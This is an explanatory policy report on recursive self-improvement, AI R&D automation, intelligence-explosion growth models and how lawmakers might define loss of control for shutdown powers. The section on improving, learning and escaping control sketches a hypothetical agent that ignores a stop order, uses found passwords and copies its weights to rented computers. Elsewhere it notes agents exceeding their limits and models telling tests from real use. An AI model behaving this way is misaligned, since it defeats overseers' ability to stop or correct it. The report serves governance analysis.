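# Recursive self-improvement and loss of control in AI: technical meaning, detection and legal definition

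## What do these terms mean, and why do lawmakers need them defined?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI improves AI systems, and the improved systems are better at making further improvements. Scientists speculated about it for decades, and the companies that build the most capable AI now use their existing systems to help build the next ones. One fear is that this could lead to loss of control, where the people responsible for an AI system can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. Lawmakers in the United States and the United Kingdom have proposed powers to shut down a system when this happens. Anyone who drafts such a power has to describe the event that permits its use in terms that an official can apply within hours and a judge can use to review the decision afterwards.

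The question became pressing in 2026. AI took over much of the engineering at the leading laboratories. At Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, Claude was writing more than 80% of new code by May, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. AI agents acted outside the limits set for them, as in a July incident involving OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Legislators proposed shutdown powers, including in the AI Kill Switch Act. On 30 November the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, warned of "a dangerous tipping point" in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, judged that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and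 that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. When the House of Lords Library briefed peers on the subject at the start of 2026, the UK had no AI-specific legislation.

### Models, weights and agents

A model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advice from experts from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes the inside of a model as layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is recorded as a number called a weight. Training sets the weights, so programmers do not write the model's behaviour line by line. The model makes an attempt, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly so that the next attempt is a little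 better. A large model repeats this with billions or trillions of examples. Its abilities end up spread across the weights, where nobody can simply read them off, so developers mostly learn what a model can do by trying it.

Running a finished model is called inference. The weights stay fixed during inference, so a model ordinarily learns nothing lasting from the questions it answers. Developers have still made large gains in performance after training by giving models better tools and by getting them to write out intermediate steps before they answer (a "chain of thought"), which takes more computing power for each answer. A regulator who looked only at training runs would miss these gains.

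On its own, a model only produces output. To make it act, developers wrap it in a scaffold, which is ordinary software that supplies prompts, tools and memory. The scaffold passes a goal to the model, which outputs an action, such as a command to run or a web page to open. The scaffold carries out the action and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is finished. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. Agents can work for hours with little human help, and they can hand parts of the work to other agents.

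How an AI can be shut down depends on these parts. The weights are a file, and an agent is a copy of that file running on a computer inside a scaffold. A company that keeps the file on its own servers can stop every copy it runs. But a company cannot recall weights it has released for public download, as Bengio and colleagues point out. A shutdown order to that company would leave other people's copies running.

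### How a company makes a new model

This report follows the making of a general-purpose system from idea to experiment, training run, evaluation and release. Bengio and colleagues divide the process into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring the product after launch. Their list is less useful here because it begins when a company already knows what it wants to build, and self-improvement depends heavily on what happens earlier.

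AI research starts with deciding what is worth trying, such as a new training method or a different mixture of data. People still make most of these decisions. In the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Evidence conflicts on how far AI could take over this work. Clune (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, presents The AI Scientist, a system that comes up with a research idea, writes the code, runs the experiments and writes the paper. One of its papers passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference, though the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. In a harder test from the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to discover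 a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published and that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

Researchers next test the idea in a low-cost experiment, usually on a small model, before trying it on a large one. AI does best at this step because the goal is fixed and a computer can score the result. Anthropic gives each of its new models the same task of making the code that trains a small model run as fast as possible without breaking it. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) cites an OpenAI employee who says the company has largely automated the training of new experimental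 models, with AI systems running the experiments that people direct.

If the idea survives, the company commits to a full training run. In pre-training, the model learns from a vast and varied body of data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, partly by showing it good examples and partly by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, so somebody has to approve the spending. Keeping the run going is easier to hand over to AI. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer asked Claude to investigate, and it found the one obscure setting responsible in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the same work would have taken a person two to three days.

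Evaluation means finding out what the new model can do and whether it is safe to use. Much of it is structured testing, which consists of trials in a controlled setting, including adversarial ones in which testers try to make the model misbehave. AI can both run and mark these trials. Anthropic already has Claude read proposed changes to its code before they are added, and uses a Claude model to judge whether other Claude sessions succeeded. A person can still decide what counts as a pass, but that decision depends on accurate marking and on the model behaving in the test as it would elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

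Release is the last step, but a new model can be helping with the next idea before then. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the subject in July 2025, and CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them to the public. A legal duty that begins at release can therefore begin after the model has started contributing to that research.

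Handing these steps to machines is called AI R&D automation. The term means that AI does the research and engineering that produces new AI, with or without human review. CSET counts any use of AI that speeds up AI research, from a programmer's autocomplete to a laboratory staffed by agents. In one study, Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own score and the strong model's score when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, in 800 hours of combined work and for about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. Compared with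 Epoch AI's 15%, the result suggests that success on one research problem is a poor guide to success on another, even when both are scored.

### Improving, learning and escaping control

Suppose a coding agent rewrites a company's training software so that the same chips produce a better model. The company uses that software to train its next model, which is a better programmer and improves the software even more. This is recursive self-improvement because each gain increases the ability to make the next. It is still recursive if engineers read and approve every change. An agent that makes a chatbot more polite also improves an AI system, but that improvement is not recursive because politeness does not help anyone build a better model.

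Some of the main sources define recursive self-improvement more strictly. The AI Security Institute applies the term to the full automation of AI research. Anthropic applies it to a system that can design and develop its own successor entirely by itself, and the company says it has not reached that point. Under these definitions, a laboratory could truthfully deny that recursive self-improvement is under way even if AI-made gains were already compounding under human direction.

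Self-directed learning is learning in which the system, not a person, chooses what to learn, from what data, or by what test of success. For example, an agent with access to its own training tools could notice that it does badly on contract law, write itself a thousand practice questions, mark its own answers and train on the results, all without being told to. This would not make it any better at building AI, so it need not lead to recursive self-improvement. The similar-sounding term "unsupervised learning" refers to an old and routine method of training on data without human-written labels. People can still choose the data and the goal, and watch the whole run.

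An unsupervised capability gain is a new or stronger ability that no responsible person ordered, reviewed or knew of when it arose. The term describes the outcome, whatever method produced it. The imaginary agent's grasp of contract law would qualify, and so might an ability that appears after an ordinary training run, since training sometimes produces capabilities that nobody predicted.

Loss of control can occur without a system learning or improving. Suppose an operator tells an agent to stop, but the agent has found some passwords, copied its weights and scaffold to rented computers elsewhere, and continues working there with the same capabilities as before. Whether this counts as loss of control depends on the definition. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The example does not meet that definition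 if the operator can get the rental firm to switch off the computers within an hour, even though the people responsible could not stop their own system during that time. The House of Lords Library also describes a passive form, which involves no disobedience by the system. People stop checking its decisions because they come too fast, are too complex to follow, or have been right so often that checking seems a waste of time.

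Public debate often conflates recursive self-improvement with loss of control. Prime Minister Burnham's statement uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean "systems that could build themselves without human control". The AI Security Institute's primer, published the same day, instead uses the phrase "no human intervention", which is quite a different condition. A driverless train runs without intervention, but the control room can still stop it. Scribner similarly argues that crossing the threshold of self-improvement is not a danger in itself. The AI Security Institute does argue that automated research could move faster than anyone can measure new abilities or test safeguards, and that the more of the work AI does, the more each generation shapes the next. Self-improvement may well make loss of control more likely, but it is not evidence that control has been lost.

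### The legal vocabulary

Emergency law has its own terms, which are easier to explain with a dangerous building than with a data centre. For example, a statute might let a city council order everyone out of a building that is about to collapse.

The statute needs definitions to establish what its words cover, such as whether a "building" includes a bridge and how unsound a wall must be before it is "dangerous". It also needs a trigger, which is the set of facts that someone must establish before the council may use the power. The trigger might be that the building is dangerous and that people inside face immediate harm. An empty, fenced-off building can therefore meet the definition of "dangerous" for years without meeting the trigger.

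The standard of proof is how sure the council has to be. Criminal courts in Britain and America require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Civil courts generally ask whether a fact is more likely than not. An official with the power to act urgently may need only reasonable grounds to believe that a building will fall, because it could fall before anyone can prove that it will.

Normally the council would have to warn the owner, hear objections and perhaps go to court before closing the building. An emergency power lets it act at once and shorten or postpone the usual procedure. For example, the council can clear the building tonight and hear the owner next week. The owner is then protected mostly by judicial review, in which a court examines whether the official acted lawfully. The judge asks whether the statute allowed the closure, whether the council followed the proper steps, and whether a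 reasonable official could have made the same decision on the evidence available. The judge does not usually ask whether closing the building was the best choice. American courts can also strike down the statute itself if it conflicts with the constitution.

Much of this carries over to AI, but an AI system is harder for an official to inspect than a cracked wall. The company holds most of the evidence about what its system is doing, particularly if it uses the system only internally. According to CSET, public knowledge of AI R&D automation depends almost wholly on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". An official deciding whether to issue an order might therefore have to rely on the account of the company it targets, or act against that account.

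This is one reason lawmakers need criteria for detecting loss of control as well as a definition of it. RAND, an American research organisation, studied loss-of-control emergencies for the British government and in July 2025 recommended that governments and developers agree on both, according to the House of Lords Library. A court needs the definition to say what loss of control is, and the official on duty needs the criteria to know what to look for. Political language seldom supplies either. The first of the four guardrails that Burnham wants governments to adopt is that AI should do "what we want", and that people should be able to notice when it doesn't and intervene. Diplomats can work with that as an aim, but it is too broad to serve as a trigger because it would cover a chatbot that gives the wrong time for a train.

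## What counts as recursive self-improvement in a technical sense?

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

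Good also called it the last invention that people would ever need to make, provided that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep ...". The longer extract at Bookmate includes this condition, but collections such as organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* often leave it out. Good therefore treated control as a separate requirement that self-improvement would not meet.

Good's 1965 argument leaves out the possibility that each improvement is harder to find than the last, which would slow the process even if better designers produce better machines. It also starts from a machine that beats people at everything. Today's systems help to improve AI while people still do much of the choosing, and the argument gives no way to tell whether that counts as recursive self-improvement. That phrase came later. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio,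 2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, with popularising it.

### The Gödel machine and the demand for proof

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) turned the idea into a mathematical design. A Gödel machine starts with a two-part program. One part works on the task, such as steering a robot, by any ordinary method. The other searches for proofs that a change to the program would be worthwhile.

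The search needs axioms, which are statements that it can take for granted. People write these in advance. They describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory, what computing time costs, how the surroundings may respond, and what the starting program contains. People also write a utility function, which is a formula for success. In Schmidhuber's main example, it is the total reward r that the machine can expect from the present moment t until the end of its life at T, given its own state s and the state of its environment:

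u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

The proof searcher then generates possible rewrites of the program, each with an attempted proof that making the rewrite now gives a higher u than leaving the program alone. When it finds a valid proof, the machine makes the change, which can replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher. Leaving the program alone would let the search continue and might lead to a better rewrite later, so the proof must show that rewriting now gives a higher u than waiting. Schmidhuber can therefore show that each rewrite is the best one available, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources.

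Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine, partly because of limits that Schmidhuber himself described. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, even if the improvement is real. If its time and memory are limited, it also has to ignore improvements whose proofs are too long for it to find.

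The more ordinary obstacle is that nobody knows how to write the axioms for a modern AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that receives an extra tool for running tests. The tool looks useful, but it might hinder a model trained for a different set-up. Proving the effect in advance would require a theory of how billions of weights respond to the tool. Engineers routinely adopt unproved changes by trying them and seeing if they work, which counts against Schmidhuber's answer to worries about unprovable improvements, that without a proof "humans cannot do much either".

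### Replacing proof with tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine does the same. It starts with one coding agent, made of a frozen model (one whose weights do not change) and a small scaffold with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats the following steps.

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
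2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a set of programming tasks and proposes a feature that would help.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten tasks, and on 50 more if it passes.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

A new agent can join even if it scores lower than its parent. This was useful because the best agent's lineage included two drops in score before the final gains.

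Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench, a test of making changes to existing software. The score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had made sensible but unspectacular changes to their scaffold. For example, they added the ability to view a file by line numbers instead of opening all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. The changes also worked with a model that had not been used to find them. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold scored 19% on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5%.

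The process is recursive only if agents with higher scores are also better at making improvements. Zhang, Hu and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at programming tasks also gets better at rewriting itself, because rewriting itself is also a programming task. They checked this with a second version of the experiment in which the original agent did all the rewriting. That version improved early on and then levelled off. The comparison suggests that the improved agents were better at making improvements, though the experiment measured this only through their programming scores.

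The model's weights stayed the same throughout, as did the tests and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, all of which people had fixed in advance. Zhang, Hu and colleagues imagine agents that rewrite their own training code to produce a new model, but they left this for later because training a model takes so much computing power.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. They point out that the earlier system also relied on a handwritten procedure for turning test results into instructions for the next change. They doubt its central assumption, that an agent that gets better at its task also gets better at rewriting its own code, holds outside programming, since getting better at writing poetry does not have that effect. Their hyperagent is a single program in which one part does the task and another part rewrites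 the whole program, including itself. Its score rose from 0 to 0.71 on predicting whether conferences accepted research papers, and from 0.06 to 0.372 on designing rewards for training a simulated robot.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also directly measured the ability to make improvements. They froze the part that does the rewriting and gave it 50 attempts to produce a better agent for an unfamiliar task, marking solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The measure, called imp@50, is the best new agent's test score minus the starting agent's. The original rewriting part scored 0, and versions that had developed on paper review and robotics scored 0.63. Most of what transferred was therefore skill at making improvements, since carrying over only the rewriting part still gave 0.62, while carrying over only the part that does the task gave 0.10.

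This is stronger evidence of recursion than a rising programming score, but two details weaken it. The starting agent scored 0 on the mathematics task because it did not give its answers in the required format, so some of the gain came from learning that format. The head start also almost disappeared in a longer test. After 200 rounds in which the agents could keep rewriting themselves, those with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues accept that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. Their system also kept its model frozen and could not change how it was scored.

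The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes three other designs. Gödel Agent alters its own code while running, and Live-SWE-Agent builds itself new tools during a software task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine treats an agent's own score as a poor guide to the quality of its descendants, so it directs its search with a measure of how productive the whole family of descendants is. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) groups Gödel Agent with Hyperagents because both can edit the procedure they use to make changes.

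### AlphaEvolve and the models that run it

The agents above rewrite their own scaffolds. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves other programs, some of which Google uses to train the Gemini models inside AlphaEvolve. The paper *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes how these models propose changes to a program and an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version. The system stores the scored programs in a database and selects some to include in the next prompt, so that the models build on earlier successes.

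Gemini's training relies heavily on multiplying large matrices, and AlphaEvolve found a way to divide up this work that made it 23% faster. Total training time fell by only 1%, because this step is a small part of the whole. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average, and simplified a circuit in an upcoming AI chip.

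Gemini helped speed up the training of Gemini, which is a feedback loop, but a weak one. If Google used all the saved time for more training, the next model would get about 1% more training, which is unlikely to make it noticeably better at finding further speedups. The effect on engineers' time may be larger. Google DeepMind reports that work on this kind of code went from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

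AlphaEvolve searches well once people have defined precisely what a good answer is, but defining it can take a lot of work. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user typically provides the evaluator and also writes a description of the problem and a simple starting program, which can be hard to get right. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that subject experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

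Its use has spread since then. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) calls it a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, and Google made the system generally available in July 2026, according to an update to the announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

### The loop across a whole laboratory

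At a large AI company, the loop involves hundreds of people and many copies of a model. The current model helps people build a new one, which the company then uses to help build the next. No program in this process edits itself, because the old model's weights stay the same while the new model is a separate one with different weights.

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, it is a scaffold that rewrites its own files. In a laboratory, it is the company's whole system for producing models, including its staff. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic foresees that each version of Claude could come from the version before it "without human involvement".

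Most of the published figures on this loop measure activity, and more activity does not necessarily produce a better model. Anthropic's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) cites company figures that AI leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, and that agent workdays per researcher at OpenAI rose elevenfold in five months.

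An assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, comes closer to measuring results. METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen at about twice their historical rate since October 2025, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. If that is right, AI is already speeding up the improvement of AI at one company. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, although Ginns and colleagues present it as independent. METR attached "substantial uncertainty" to its estimate. The assessment also does not establish that each new model speeds up progress more than the last one did.

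### Three questions that sort the cases

These systems differ in so many ways that a single label hides more than it explains. Three questions separate them.

The first is what the process changes, which may be the scaffold, the training data, the weights or a successor model. This determines how far the improvement can go, since a better scaffold can only make better use of the model inside it. It also determines where an inspector would have to look. An agent can rewrite its scaffold in minutes, while training a new large model occupies a data centre for weeks.

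The second is which decisions people still make. In every working system described here, people chose the goal and how to score it. The systems differ in who makes the other decisions. Nobody approves each change in a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, whereas engineers decide whether to adopt what AlphaEvolve finds.

The third is whether the gain improves the ability to make further gains, which is what makes the process recursive. Some work described as recursive self-improvement does not meet this condition. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a model that repeatedly criticises and revises its answers. The model's score on programming problems rose from 0.672 to 0.795 over as many as 20 cycles, with the most efficient gains in the early cycles, but the model did not get better at revising.

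Programs that learned Go and chess by playing against themselves are harder to classify. As such a program improves, it has stronger opponents to learn from, so its progress leads to further progress. But people designed the learning algorithm, and it stayed the same, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out.

| Case | What changes | What people still decide | Does the gain improve the ability to make gains? |
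|---|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine (hypothetical) | Successor | Good leaves this open | Yes, by assumption |
| Gödel machine (theoretical) | Any part of its own program | Axioms and utility function | It can, because a rewrite may replace the proof searcher |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Scaffold | Model, tests, rules for parents and archive | Yes, in programming, on indirect evidence |
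| Hyperagents | Scaffold, including the part that rewrites it | Model, tasks, scoring and, in the main experiments, the rule for parents | Yes, on a direct measure, but without proven acceleration |
| Gödel Agent | Its own running code | Task and score | Possible by design |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Scaffold | Tasks and scoring | The search selects for it |
| Live-SWE-Agent | Scaffold, mainly tools | Software problems to solve | Its scores on software problems do not settle this |
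| AlphaEvolve, as Google uses it | Training code, data-centre scheduling and chips for the successor | Problem, starting program, scoring, adoption | Slightly, through faster training |
| Self-play in Go and chess | Data and weights | Game and learning algorithm | Only through stronger opponents |
| Revising answers (Sahoo and colleagues) | Answers | Model, tasks, stopping rules | No |
| AI company in 2026 | Successor | Priorities, spending, release | Probably, on uncertain evidence |

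No working system in the table combines a new model, little human decision-making and a clear gain in the ability to improve. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents run with little supervision, but they cannot change the underlying model. The companies produce new models, but people still run the process.

### Where recent definitions draw the line

Recent definitions disagree mainly because they use different columns of that table. Anthropic's definition requires AI to build its successor without people. Ginns and colleagues also leave no role for people, but they specify the steps. The system has to come up with a change to itself or its successor, make the change, test it and adopt it.

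Under this wording, a single run of the Darwin Gödel Machine arguably counts as recursive self-improvement. The agent proposes and writes the change, an automatic test evaluates it, and the system adds the new agent to the archive, while people only watch. Oddly, the definition would then include a two-week university experiment but exclude a company that used AI to double its rate of progress, if the company's staff approved the changes. The definition also needs to specify which kinds of human involvement matter, because writing the test could count as involvement, and people will have written some part of any system.

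*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an AI system that designs and creates a better one, which does the same in turn. This chain of successors is central to Conitzer's description, but Anthropic's definition does not require it. Anthropic's definition would cover an AI that built its successor entirely alone, even if the successor was better at medicine but no better at AI research and the process could not continue.

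The *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit that works on security policy, defines recursive self-improvement as a feedback loop, with no mention of people. In this loop, an AI system improves its own architecture, training process or code in a way that makes it "meaningfully more capable", then uses the improved version to make further improvements. IST thinks this is already emerging inside the leading companies.

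The table below applies each definition to four cases.

| Definition | Darwin Gödel Machine | AlphaEvolve speeding up Gemini's training | AI company in 2026 | AI that builds its successor alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Security and Technology | Yes | Doubtful, because the gain is small | Emerging | Yes, if the successor makes further gains |
| Conitzer | Yes, if a new scaffold makes a new AI system | No | Not yet | Yes, if the successor does the same |
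| Ginns and colleagues | Arguably | No | Not yet | Yes |
| Anthropic | No, because the model stays the same | No | Not yet | Yes |

Recursive self-improvement can also be graded by degree. Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, proposes five levels: (1) ordinary help with research, (2) automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal, (3) systems that form their own hypotheses and alter their own structure, (4) systems that do most of the research process, and (5) the complete loop. AlphaEvolve would sit at the second level and the Darwin Gödel Machine roughly at the third. The commentary classes every public case so far as partial or "weak" self-improvement. A scale suits a gradual process better than a yes-or-no definition does, but this one mixes how much the AI does with how much the gains compound. A laboratory could reach the fourth level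 by automating most of its research, even if each new model brought a smaller improvement than the last.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) is trying to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development. In August 2026 it began an $875,000 project on this with the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks. *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) acknowledges that there is no agreement on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause. IST expects improvements that build on each other across models, tools and the software that coordinates agents, rather than a single breakthrough. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, project leader Krystal Jackson discusses how to separate recursive self-improvement from routine development and which configurations call for stronger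 safeguards.

IST's definition implies that AI that only helps with a single improvement is part of routine development, and that self-improvement begins when the improved system goes on to produce the next one. But that is now routine too. Google trains Gemini with code that Gemini helped to write, and Anthropic's engineers use each Claude to build the next. Whether a system counts then depends almost entirely on whether the gain makes it "meaningfully" more capable, which the definition does not quantify. A 1% cut in training time probably wouldn't qualify and a doubled rate of progress probably would, but a regulator would have to decide the cases in between.

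## When does self-improvement speed up, and when does it run out?

A definition that depends on whether a gain is "meaningful" needs a measure of how much each gain contributes to the next. Economists have adapted one from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. It shows that the same feedback loop can speed up or slow down, depending on two numbers that researchers can estimate only roughly so far.

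### The growth model

Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, the same chips do twice as much work. Let I stand for research effort, such as the number of researchers. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the standard equation, which in these letters is:

growth rate of A = θ · I^λ · A^(−β)

The growth rate is proportional, like a percentage per year, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well effort adds up when researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.6, progress would be only about 1.5 times as fast, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about 30% if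 effort stays the same.

With human researchers, I grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose that AI does all the research. Each doubling of efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so I rises in step with A. Replacing I with a multiple of A gives:

growth rate of A ∝ A^λ · A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

Growth therefore accelerates only if λ is larger than β, meaning the extra researchers more than make up for the harder ideas. Economists usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. The returns parameter r is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant percentage rate.

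Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table gives the doubling times for two cases in which the first doubling takes a year.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns parameter r | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 93% | 107% |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 11.2 months | 12.9 months |
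| Eleventh doubling | 6 months | 24 months |
| Time to complete ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | 7.5 years | 13.9 years |

In the slower case, progress never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the last. In the faster case, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 15 years, after which the equation has no finite answer. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. The equation would stop fitting reality before then, perhaps after a very large gain.

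### What the equation leaves out

The equation assumes that every gain feeds back into research immediately. In practice, a company has to build the improved system first. Ord calls the length of one improvement cycle the "generation time". If it has a minimum, however short, such as a three-month training run, only a limited number of cycles fit before any given date, so capability cannot become infinite by then. Growth could still accelerate alarmingly, and even outpace any exponential, because each cycle can bring a larger jump than the last.

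Ord also describes the model as a "labour explosion", in which greater efficiency gives a company more copies of a researcher rather than a more intelligent one. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI alone has the computing power to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI needs no more computing power than today's systems. The group, which includes senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, accepts that the equation may not hold for a workforce of that size. Economists have checked such models against growth of only a few per cent a year.

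The speed-up also depends on the assumption that AI does all the research. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, and the rest had to wait for them, research could never run more than ten times faster. Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. Models can get around this in mathematics and programming by learning from their own attempts, which a computer can check, but biology depends more on slow and costly experiments.

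The value of r also cannot stay above 1 forever, because software will eventually reach physical limits. Davidson and Houlden treat the distance to those limits as a separate quantity in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. An acceleration that started close to the limits would end soon, even with a high r.

### Estimates of r

Epoch AI's best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers measure how much each change improves its play, and Epoch AI converted these gains into equivalent amounts of extra computing time. It measured effort by the number of tests the developers ran. The resulting r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the threshold of 1 is only slightly more than one standard error away. Median estimates for four other kinds of software, including computer vision, were above 1, but each rested on a single average growth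 rate. Epoch AI gives the chess result more weight and concludes that the data are not strong evidence for an explosion driven by software alone.

More recent estimates are higher. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The 90% intervals are wide. Two of the three include values well below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Chan and colleagues use the averages of these estimates and a first doubling time of 4.5 months to calculate that full automation would make progress ten times faster than today within about 17 months.

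That calculation depends on more than r. It uses an average λ of 1.40, which means doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress. Jones's model normally caps λ at 1 because researchers get in each other's way. Halving both λ and β leaves r unchanged at about 1.4, but the tenfold speedup would then take about 32 months. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it does so depends on the gap between λ and β.

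In the historical data, computing power grew rapidly while software improved, so some of the apparent gains from research may have come from more chips. This would make the estimates of r too high. But most estimates also omit improvements made after pre-training, which could make them too low.

All of this concerns a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask instead whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself while people still do part of the work. The loop's strength is how much a model's capabilities rise when algorithms improve, multiplied by how much those capabilities speed up the search for better algorithms. By their rough calculation, a one-point rise in Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has to make AI research at least 15% more productive for acceleration to sustain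 itself. They put the actual figure at about 9% since the launch of coding agents, and rising.

The 9% figure rests on what AI companies report about how much the tools help their engineers. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The best current evidence suggests that AI is speeding up AI research but has not yet set off a self-sustaining process, though the margin is small compared with the uncertainty.

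### Could a shortage of computing power halt the process?

AI research needs researchers to think of ideas and computing power to test them. Millions of AI systems doing research might have to wait for chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this as one of the strongest objections to the idea of an intelligence explosion that relies only on better software.

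Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for evidence in how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and chips from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the companies' response gives an idea of how well chips can replace researchers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input limits output, just as extra bicycle frames are useless without wheels.

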